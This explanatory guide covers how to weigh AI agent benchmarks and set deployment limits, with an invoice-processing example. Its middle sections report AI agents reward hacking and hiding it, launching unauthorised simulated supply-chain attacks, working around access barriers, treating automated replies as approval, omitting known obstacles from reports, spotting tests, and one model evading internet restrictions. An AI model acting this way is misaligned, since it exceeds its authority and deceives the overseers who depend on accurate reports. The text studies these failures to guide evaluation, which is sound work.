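A company can collect its own human comparison by giving several analysts the same past reconciliation, removing their names, and grading their work with the rubric it uses for agents. If half the analysts fail a criterion, the criterion may be stricter than the company's normal standard. To measure consistency, the company would have to give each analyst a similar job later rather than the same one, because remembering the first job would give the analyst an unfair advantage.

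### Results for older models

Published scores also go out of date. In ShellBench, an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 21.1% of its runs at an estimated 15 cents each, while an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 39.7% at about 5 cents each. A company that rejected DeepSeek's models because of the August results could have been wrong within months.

But the newest model's score may also be irrelevant to a company that uses a different model. The company may have approved an older one, or chosen a cheap one because it has thousands of jobs a day. GPT-6 Luna costs little more than a cent per run but passed only 18.8%. A lower price doesn't always mean much worse results, though, since GPT-6.1 Sol costs about a sixth as much as Astra and passed 61.4%. Some tested models may not even be available to the public yet. Meta, for example, gave Koc and colleagues access to Muse Wonder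 Full through a private connection.

When a benchmark result is old, it is better to look for a result on the exact model and settings in use than to add points to the old score, because nobody knows in advance which kinds of work the next model will do better.

### Why scores can also be too high

The faults considered so far mostly make agents look worse than they are, but others make them look better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in changing, real-world settings. It cites a study in which an agent's code worked, but people had to spend considerable effort on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

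One reason benchmarks can overstate useful performance is that their instructions are clearer than many real requests. Designers have to specify a task precisely to grade it automatically, and developers can then train models on very similar tasks. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this lets an agent do well on the test without acquiring the broader skill. GDPval's requests are also very complete, so a company whose managers write one-line requests should expect worse results than the published scores suggest.

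Models may also have been trained on the answers. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, which AI developers commonly include in training data. To look for signs of this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and the exact fix when given little more than the problem's ID number.

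A model's prior knowledge of the software can hide the effect of a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. The 31 problems are worth about six percentage points on the benchmark. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a score of 80% does not show how much each contributed.

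Agents can also exploit the way a test is graded, raising their score without doing the work it is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed long, realistic trials and describe it as common when agents run unsupervised, though they do not estimate how often it happens. The multiple answers that Mercor found in APEX-Agents are an example from office work.

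### Code that passed tests but not review

The most direct evidence of overstatement comes from METR's study of code review. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Almost all had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI, and it asked them not to penalise changes for lacking new tests, which real contributions often need.

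After METR adjusted for how strictly the maintainers judged human work, the maintainers would still not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some did not solve the original problem, even though the tests were designed to check that. GPT-5 had markedly more code quality problems than the Anthropic models.

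Maintainers' fussiness about small details does not explain the result. METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer considered it at least about 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, but the agents still scored only roughly half as high as they had on the automatic tests.

METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and its agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, so it doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers had improved about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best when released. All five models now have successors, which may therefore have narrowed the gap, but this study can't show whether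 they have.

In an earlier, smaller study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results aren't directly comparable. In a separate study, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down open-source developers. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Those tools are old now, but the result shows that a model can solve half the problems in a benchmark and still fail to save its users time.

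### When to adjust a score up or down

Benchmark scores are most likely to understate an agent's usefulness to a user who works alongside it. The user can choose a higher effort setting, answer the agent's questions, and add missing sources to an otherwise good report. A strict rubric like ShellBench's gives a report without sources no credit, but the user can add them in a few minutes. The upward adjustment to the score should be larger for work the user can check quickly, and for models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 that improve a lot with more effort.

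The same score may overstate performance for a company that uses the agent's output without reading it. Nobody would correct an invented phone number, ask for missing sources or choose the best of three attempts. Overstatement is most likely when a test checks less than a reader would, as with SWE-bench Verified, or when its answers have been public for years. Vague requests and cheaper models lower performance further. Faulty tests could still make a score too low, but they wouldn't make an unsupervised agent any more consistent.

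A company can measure whether a test understates or overstates an agent's useful performance on its own work. Koc and colleagues suggest having independent reviewers grade whole submissions and record what they had to check or correct before using them. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 trial jobs, and the finance manager regrades 20 of the passes and 20 of the fails. She rejects four of the 20 passes and finds ten of the 20 fails good enough to use. Her estimate of the useful success rate is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.5 × 40, or 68%, eight points above the test score. But samples this small could make the estimate wrong by about 11 points either way, so she can't be sure that the test was too harsh. If her decision depends on those eight points, she will have to regrade most of the 100 jobs.

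## How much weight a narrow test deserves

A finance manager may not have time to regrade most of 100 trial jobs, so she may rely on a published benchmark. The benchmark is free, but its tasks, files and software differ from hers. Suppose she reads that GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs on ShellBench and wants to know whether it can match her supplier invoices to payments. To predict from that score how well it would do in her office, she has to make several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

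### From a test to a job

| Inference | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| From the tasks in the test to the kind of work they represent | Too few tasks, a biased selection, wrong grades, or agents that pass by cheating |
| From that kind of work to a job in this workplace | Different files, vaguer requests, other permissions, or a different use for the output |
| From the tested model and harness to the ones in use this month | A new version, other instructions or tools, or a different effort setting |

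Each of these inferences depends on the one before it, so strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. If ShellBench had 10,000 tasks, the manager would know Astra's pass rate on everyday assistant tasks very precisely. But Koc and colleagues based the tasks on personal requests, not professional ones, so she would still know little about how Astra handles a company's invoices.

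Even if a test's tasks match the job, the value of a score depends on how the agent's work will be used. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton researchers sent to the US standards body NIST, recommends that claims about test results specify whether the agent will work alone or with a person involved. It points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to replace them.

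Testing the same model that will be deployed is not enough either, because its score also depends on the test settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, notes that OpenAI's test settings, including the instructions and tools, can differ from those in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists 42.6%. OpenAI published each model's best score at any effort setting, and its figure may also include partial credit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that raising limits on computing power changed both how capable agents appeared and how fast the leading models appeared to improve.

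### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. An arithmetic test with wordy questions may partly measure reading, so a child who reads slowly could fail it despite being good at arithmetic.

HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions, has a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria in a rubric, even when the extra length makes them less useful. OpenAI therefore deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol 58.4 to 55.6. After it, Sol led 57.0 to 56.5. Rubrics for office reports could also reward length that the managers reading them don't want.

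Cheating (the reward hacking described earlier) is a more serious threat to validity. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Someone therefore has to check how an agent passed before treating the pass as evidence of skill.

A test can also leave out much of the work its name suggests. Koc and colleagues compared the designs of 27 agent benchmarks, including their own. Of the other 26, only four reported starting every task in a realistic workspace that included files the task did not need, and only seven reported that at least two people had checked every task. The comparison covers only what researchers reported, and the team chose features on which its own benchmark does well. Still, it suggests that many tests don't require agents to find the relevant files among irrelevant ones, as office work often does.

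Researchers can check a test's construct validity by seeing whether higher scores on it go with better results elsewhere. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, predicted gains on its other held-out tests much better than gains on older versions of HealthBench did. A company could run several agents on its own past jobs and check whether their ranking matches the benchmark's, but with only three or four agents, the rankings could easily match by chance.

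### How much the choice of tasks matters

Even a valid test includes only some of the tasks it could have. The standard error of a score estimates how much the score would typically vary across sets of similar tasks. If an agent attempts n independent tasks once each and passes a share p of them, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 62.5% on 100 tasks, this is √(0.625 × 0.375/100), or about 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 53% to 72%.

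As with severe failures, repeating the same tasks makes the estimate only slightly more precise, because repeats average out only the random variation between runs of the same task. Based on Astra's passes and fails, the variance is about 0.147 between tasks and 0.088 between runs of the same task. With m runs of each of n tasks, the standard error is √((0.147 + 0.088/m)/n).

| Test design | Total runs | Standard error |
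|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 tasks, three runs each | 300 | 4.2 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 3.8 points |
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | 2.8 points |

These figures are for one harness and effort level. The error in Astra's published score may be a little smaller, because that score is an average over several harnesses and effort levels. But the formula assumes that researchers chose the tasks at random, so it can't correct for a biased selection. The close agreement between repeated attempts at the whole benchmark, noted earlier, could make the score seem more precise than it is, since every attempt used the same 100 tasks.

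Astra's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is only 1.1 points. If each model had attempted a separate set of 100 tasks once, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.9 points. But they attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the tasks on which the models' results differ.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks once. They get the same result on 79, the first alone passes 11, and the second alone passes 10, so the first leads by one point. The standard error of that lead is √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n), where a and b are the shares of tasks that only one agent passes and n is the number of tasks. Here it is about 4.6 points, which is a third less than if the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks, but still far larger than the lead. If the agents kept differing on 21% of tasks, it would take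 about 6,700 tasks to establish a 1.1-point lead with 95% confidence.

Koc and colleagues compared safety failures with a paired method. Gemini 4 Carbon's failure rate was 11.1 points higher than Astra's, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were selected. Among runs that left files, the interval for the difference between Claude Code and Codex was −0.4 to 1.3 points. That interval includes zero, so the harness with more failures in this test might have fewer in another.

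At the team's estimated prices, 100 attempts with Astra cost about $91 more than 100 with Sol and yield about one extra pass, an advantage that might disappear with different tasks. The models may still differ in quality, since the same data are also compatible with a lead of several points for either one.

### What passes and failures prove

Suppose the finance manager's agent treats a supplier's credit note as an invoice and adds it to the amount owed. She gives it the same files five more times, and it makes the same mistake every time. She now knows the agent has a fault, however many other reconciliations it gets right. If it had handled the credit note correctly every time, she would know much less, because it might still go wrong when a credit note is in another currency or part of a forwarded email.

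She has to reproduce the failure because a single failure may come from a faulty grader, a broken tool or chance. Even a reproducible failure shows that a fault exists but not how often it will matter. If her suppliers send one credit note a year, she can deal with it herself. A long record of passes puts an upper bound on the failure rate, by the 3/n rule given earlier, but only for work like that tested.

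The asymmetry reverses when the question is what an agent can do. One genuine success proves the agent can do a task, while a failure may only mean it needed better instructions or more time. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model could break into a network should therefore give great weight to one success, but a manager who needs every invoice matched correctly should give more weight to the failures.

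A real, reproducible failure can also be irrelevant to the job at hand. An agent that repeatedly miscounts the mugs without steam in a photograph, as in Humanity's First Exam, might still be suitable for matching typed invoices with a bank's spreadsheet, because that job involves no pictures. If suppliers start sending photographs of paper invoices, the failure becomes a reason to test the agent again.

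However, the agent may see every mug but lose count, in which case it could also miscount invoices. The manager can check this by giving it a typed list of mugs, some marked "steam" and some "no steam", and asking how many have no steam. If it counts correctly every time, the problem is probably in reading images, and she can disregard it for typed work. If it miscounts the list too, she should test its counting on her own files.

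### Two tests of whether Astra stays within its limits

Two results published in September 2026 seem to contradict each other. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on one of its tests. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs. Both tests used security exercises, but any employer would want to know what they examined, which is whether an agent respects the limits of its assignment when it can't finish the work within them.

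OpenAI built its test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which an agent has to break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also hid text in a nearby service that was part of the test's infrastructure. The agent had no permission to attack that service, and doing so took considerable effort. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

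AISI placed agents in simulations of difficult security tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The agents could attempt a supply-chain attack by slipping malicious code into open-source projects outside the exercise that other people rely on. No real project was at risk, because other language models generated the responses to the agents' commands. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the 29.2% figure and says AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

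| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Two planted services inside the test's infrastructure | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| What counted | A substantial attack | A completed supply-chain attack |
| Cyber safeguards | Off | Classifiers off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both of Astra's figures can be true because they measure its behaviour in different situations. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's. A harsher test alone would not explain this reversal, since it would have raised the rates for both models.

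Several differences could explain this reversal. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and what Astra learned may have carried over to planted services better than to outside software. AISI's figure counts only completed attacks, so if Sol was less skilled, it may have made failed attempts that weren't counted. Astra also often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. An agent may take more risks if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better than usual if it suspects a trap. AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of its results, but thinks similar behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

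The wording of the instructions had a large effect. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's test, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was in scope, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out that access more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% in the later press report. The two figures may come from different rounds of testing, because AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. Neither figure measures how often Astra exceeds its authority in general.

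In AISI's test, Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. Help Net Security reports that the reply told it to use its best judgement. This habit could cause trouble in an office, so a company could check whether its own agent treats a supplier's automatic acknowledgement as approval for a payment.

For the finance manager, OpenAI's workplace tests are more relevant than either of these. In one, agents ran into barriers such as an "access denied" message, mostly in low-stakes situations. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, and Sol in 64%. In another, agents used email, sales and project-management software. Under the default policy, which tells the agent when to get a user's approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of runs, and Sol in 7.4%. OpenAI designed this test to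 provoke mistakes, so the rates for ordinary work are probably lower. But the results show that the 0% on planted services does not extend to payments.

### What should raise or lower a test's weight

For someone choosing an agent for a particular job, these considerations matter roughly in this order:

1. The tasks should resemble the job in their files, requests, permissions and output. A security exercise or a photograph of mugs deserves little weight for typed accounts, however carefully researchers ran the test.
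2. The tested model, harness and effort setting should be the ones in use. An old result loses weight with every change, especially a change of model.
3. Passing should require what the job requires. A test gains weight if people have confirmed the grades on whole pieces of work, and loses it if agents can pass by cheating or writing more.
4. A failure that recurs on relevant work should count heavily, even if it affects only one task. Passes should count only for conditions like those tested.
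5. The test should include many different tasks. A ranking deserves little weight if a paired interval for the difference includes zero.
6. The agent should have had little reason to think it was in a test. Apollo Research, which also examined Astra before release, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about how well aligned Astra is.
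7. A developer's test of its own model should gain weight once outsiders get a similar result from a different set-up. If they get a different one, as AISI did, the details of both tests matter more than either score.

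## Whether test results should limit deployment

Even when a test deserves a lot of weight, the finance manager still has to decide what to let her agent do. If it prepared 97% of supplier payments correctly in the test, she could keep it away from payments, let it prepare them for her approval, or let it pay small bills alone. Some researchers want agents to reach minimum scores before they act alone. Others would rely more on supervised trials and the judgement of the people who use the agent. The requirements could also become stricter as an agent gains autonomy and its errors can do more harm.

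Two examples illustrate the implications of these views. One agent drafts letters to suppliers, which an employee reads and edits before sending. Another pays suppliers from the company's bank account.

### Minimum scores before an agent acts alone

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot, in which its mistakes can't affect real systems, to live work. They compare this with aviation, where systems must be certified before they enter service. Minimums set in advance are harder to relax once a company has spent six months and a lot of money on a project. They also give an auditor something to check, unlike a manager's good impression of the agent.

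However, they regard a passing score as necessary but not sufficient for deployment. They warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use the scores to justify deploying an agent too soon. An agent may also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user doesn't want, so human oversight and monitoring must continue after it passes.

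A developer could easily game a threshold on the consistency score by making the agent give up on anything difficult, because an agent that fails every time gets full marks. A company would also need to set a minimum success rate on the same cases.

For the drafting assistant, a high threshold could do more harm than good. At the prices in the delegation sum, an agent with a 60% success rate saves $39 a job if the manager catches every failure. A 90% minimum would rule out that agent and lose the saving. The payment agent needs a threshold much more, but that threshold has to limit wrong payments directly rather than set a minimum success rate. An agent could meet a 99% minimum and still send one payment in a hundred to the wrong company.

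### Supervised pilots and user choice

Anthropic comes close to the opposite view. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) recommends monitoring agents after release and argues against rules that prescribe one form of oversight, such as human approval of every action. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in fewer restrictions. Programmers can also undo mistakes more easily than most office workers can.

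A pilot has a great advantage over a published benchmark because it uses the company's own files, requests and software, so the manager doesn't have to guess whether the results carry over to her office. She can also give credit for work that a strict rubric would fail, as in ShellBench's dinner task.

This approach suits the drafting assistant well. A poor letter wastes only a few minutes, and employees who find the assistant useless will stop using it. A pilot of the payment agent is too small to find rare errors. If the agent makes 200 payments without a serious mistake, the 3/n bound still allows an error rate as high as 1.5%, or nine bad payments a month for a company that makes 600.

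User choice is also a weaker argument when the agent harms someone who did not choose it, such as a supplier waiting for payment. Supervision tends to weaken after the pilot. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes as output grew. A pilot may therefore test an agent under closer supervision than it will have afterward.

### Requirements that rise with autonomy and harm

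The Princeton researchers also argue that minimum scores should depend on what the agent does. They accept lower accuracy from an agent that assists a person than from one that works alone. Princeton University's response to the US government applies the same reasoning to harm, saying that a customer-service chatbot that handles financial transactions needs higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant.

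The response uses Safety Integrity Levels as a model. Engineers use these levels for equipment that prevents industrial accidents, such as a valve that shuts off a gas supply. The worse the consequences of a dangerous failure, the lower its probability must be and the more rigorous the development process must be. Each of the four levels allows roughly a tenth of the failure probability of the level below it.

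Under such a scheme, the drafting assistant would have to meet modest requirements and the payment agent very strict ones. The Princeton researchers doubt that ordinary progress will soon produce agents that meet the strictest requirements, because the last few percentage points of failure are much harder to eliminate than the first few. But risk depends on an agent's permissions as well as its error rate, so a company can meet a strict requirement by removing permissions. An agent that can pay only £100 at a time doesn't need as good a record as one that can empty the account.

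Deciding which category an agent belongs to is difficult. If the drafting assistant writes a letter accepting a disputed charge of £30,000 and a busy employee sends it unread, the assistant has in effect acted alone, although nobody changed its permissions. A company therefore has to classify an agent by what people do with its output, and check from time to time that they still read it.

| Approach | Drafting assistant | Payment agent |
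|---|---|---|
| Minimum scores | Can block an agent that saves money despite frequent errors | Useful if the limits apply to wrong payments and not to average success |
| Pilots and user choice | Usually enough | Too few cases to reveal rare errors, and suppliers have no say |
| Requirements that rise with autonomy and harm | Modest, as long as someone reads each draft | Strict limits, or permissions that rule out the worst errors |

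Graded requirements work best for both agents, but they don't replace the other two approaches. The company still needs a pilot to collect evidence about its own work, and minimum scores so that it doesn't declare the pilot a success out of enthusiasm.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers make a similar decision before each release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always tell users accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

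The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It also reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not identify.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. This trade-off matters for any minimum score, because an agent that tries harder to finish the month's payments may complete more of them but also be more willing to work around a missing approval. A test that counted only completed tasks could have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like a straightforward improvement.

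Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had told customers on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that they could delegate tasks with greater confidence. As evidence, it cited its test with planted services, described above, which covered only one kind of boundary.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model got around restrictions on its internet access. Mint reports that this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause was separate from the decision not to release GPT-6.1. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

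On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But it also reports that they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

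For the finance manager, that could mean an agent that fails to open three invoices, reconciles the rest and doesn't mention the problem. This behaviour resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1, but OpenAI may have measured the two faults differently. Without comparable scores for both models, outsiders can't tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI held them to the same standard. The card also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

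The decision shows that a large developer will sometimes let test results delay a product. But Jain's "bar" was OpenAI's own judgement, which a customer could not have checked. The bar was also for a public release, so a model that meets it may still be unsuitable for paying invoices.

### How companies test agents in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and included 20 detailed case studies. It found that 68% of production agents carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. This practice is closer to permanent supervision than to deploying agents once they pass a benchmark threshold. Companies may have given newer models more freedom since the survey, and the survey can't show whether human evaluation caught most of the errors.

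Few companies will see enough serious errors of their own to learn much from them. Princeton University's response therefore recommends a reporting system like the one in US aviation, which collects anonymous, structured incident reports. Each report would identify the kind of reliability problem involved. For example, an agent that pays a duplicate invoice on some runs but not others has a consistency problem. If it pays duplicates only when the invoice is a scan, it has a robustness problem. The distinction helps because running the job again might reveal the first problem but not the second.

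### Binding rules and advice

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for accuracy and robustness, but mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Other articles require providers to test the systems against metrics and probability thresholds they define in advance, and require human oversight in proportion to each system's risks and autonomy.

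The Act therefore contains both minimum scores and graded requirements, but it leaves the provider to work out the numbers, so an 85% success rate might be appropriate for one system and unlawful for another.

Companies do not have to meet these duties yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that matches supplier invoices would not normally count as high-risk, because accounts payable is not on the list. The same agent probably would count if the company used it to decide which employees to promote.

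The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The guidance does not cover what score is good enough for a particular job.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers say the draft should cover reliability more fully. They say it treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, and evaluators to publish the full records of runs. Buyers could usefully ask suppliers about these points even if NIST never adopts the recommendations.

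| Rule or recommendation | Status | Effect on an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably none, unless the company also uses it for a high-risk purpose |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Voluntary | Helps the company judge a supplier's test results |
| Princeton recommendations | Advice | Suggest minimum scores, regular retests and incident reports |
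| OpenAI's standard for release | One developer's decision | Affects which models are on sale, not what a customer lets them do |

For most office agents, then, the law does not set a pass mark. The company has to choose its own.

### An agent that processes supplier invoices

A hypothetical company receives 600 supplier invoices a month and spends £5 of staff time on each. If an agent prepared the payments and the finance manager approved them, the cost would fall to £2 per invoice. The manager decides that errors may use up no more than £1 of the £3 saving.

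She first lists the possible errors and what each would cost. Then she divides the £1 among them, which gives a limit for each class of error.

| Class | Example | Cost of one error | Limit | Average loss per invoice at the limit | Error-free cases needed to show the limit is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Expense recorded under the wrong heading | £10 | 3% | 30p | 100 |
| Moderate | Missed invoice, so the supplier gets paid late | £100 | 0.3% | 30p | 1,000 |
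| Serious | Second payment of the same invoice | £1,000 | 0.02% | 20p | 15,000 |
| Severe | Large payment to a stranger's account | £20,000 | 0.001% | 20p | 300,000 |

The last column comes from the 3/n rule. At 600 invoices a month, the company would need just over two years to reach 15,000 cases and more than 41 years to reach 300,000. Testing can realistically show that minor and moderate errors are rare enough, but for serious and severe errors the company will have to rely partly on approval steps and permissions.

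#### The test set

An analyst picks 300 of last year's invoices at random, then adds 60 difficult cases, including credit notes, duplicates with a new invoice number, part-payments and requests to change bank details. A few cases have an attachment that won't open, and the agent passes these only if it reports the problem. These cases check for the fault that OpenAI reported in GPT-6.2.

The analyst keeps the two groups separate. The random invoices show how often errors would occur in a normal month, and the awkward ones show what kinds of mistake the agent can make. Mixing them would exaggerate the error rate.

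For each case, he restores copies of the ledger and mailbox to their state on the day the invoice arrived, so the agent can't look up what the company did. The copies have no connection to the bank. A colleague checks the expected answers, because some of last year's payments may have been wrong.

The agent processes each random invoice once. It processes each awkward one five times with the same request, and once with each of five rewordings of that request. That makes 900 runs, which would cost about $990 at the average price of a GPT-6 Astra run in ShellBench. Grading costs more, even though a program can check the supplier, amount and date and people only have to read the agent's notes.

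Suppose the agent makes seven minor errors on the random invoices and no errors of any other kind. That is an error rate of 2.3%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 4.4%, so the agent hasn't met the 3% limit. On the awkward invoices, it treats one supplier's credit note as a bill in all five runs and pays a renumbered duplicate in two of the five. It also makes more mistakes when the request says "clear" the invoices instead of "process" them.

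Each fault needs a different remedy. The company gives all credit notes to staff because the agent always gets them wrong. The agent sometimes misses a duplicate invoice, so an ordinary program now holds any invoice that matches the supplier and amount of a recent payment. The program will also hold genuine bills, such as the monthly rent, which someone has to release. Staff use a fixed request to avoid problems with wording.

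The analyst then tests the agent on 300 new random invoices, because the company has already adjusted its system to the old ones. The agent makes three minor errors and nothing worse. The upper bound on the rate of minor errors is now 2.6%, which is within the limit. For moderate errors it is 1%, still more than three times the limit.

#### Running the agent alongside staff

For the next two months, staff process all 1,200 invoices as usual without seeing the agent's work, and the analyst investigates every difference. If the agent makes no moderate or serious errors, it has now handled 1,500 invoices without one, and the upper bound falls to 0.2%, which meets the limit for moderate errors. A single such error would raise the bound to 0.32%, and the company would have to keep testing.

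These invoices provide somewhat less evidence than 1,500 independent cases would, because the same suppliers send similar bills each month. The comparison also can't detect errors that the agent and the staff both make. But it shows how often staff are wrong when the agent is right, which gives the company the human baseline that most benchmarks lack.

The 0.2% rate of serious errors is still ten times the limit. The manager can meet the limit by catching nine in ten of these errors before she releases payments. To test this, the analyst adds 30 wrong payments to her approval queue over three months, and the software prevents any of them from reaching the bank. If the manager stops all 30, she probably misses no more than about 10% of such errors, which would reduce the rate from 0.2% to the 0.02% limit. The agent's real mistakes may be harder to spot than the planted ones, so the analyst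 should model the planted errors on mistakes agents made in earlier tests.

No affordable test can rule out the severe errors, so the bank lets the agent pay only accounts on an approved list, which the agent can't edit. When a supplier asks to change its bank details, an employee calls the supplier at a number the company already has.

#### Widening and withdrawing permission

The agent gains permissions in stages.

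| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do | When the next stage starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Read invoices and write proposed payments to a new file | Check the proposals and enter the payments | The agent has met the limits for minor and moderate errors, and staff have used its drafts for a month |
| Approved actions | Enter payments with the bank, which holds them | Release or reject each payment | After three months, if the manager has stopped all 30 planted errors and the company has found no serious error |
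| Reversible actions alone | Update the ledger through a log that can reverse each change, and schedule payments under £100 for two days later | Read the daily list, cancel mistakes, and redo 30 random invoices a month | There is no further stage, and larger payments always need approval |

The £100 cap in the last stage follows from the earlier figures. Without an approver, up to 0.2% of payments could be wrong. At no more than £100 each, these errors would cost at most 20p per payment on average, which is what the manager allowed for serious errors. The two-day delay adds protection only if someone reads the list before the bank sends the money, because the payment can't be reversed after that.

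She writes the rule for withdrawing permission before the agent starts work, when nobody is yet used to the time it saves:

- After a severe error, or any attempt to get around a permission, the agent goes back to drafting the same day.
- The same applies if it hides an obstacle it knew about.
- Two serious errors within three months send it back one stage.

An agent exactly at the 0.02% limit would cause an average of 0.36 serious errors in three months. Its chance of causing two or more is about 5%, so an acceptable agent would seldom lose its permissions under this rule by chance. To regain them, the agent has to pass new cases based on what went wrong.

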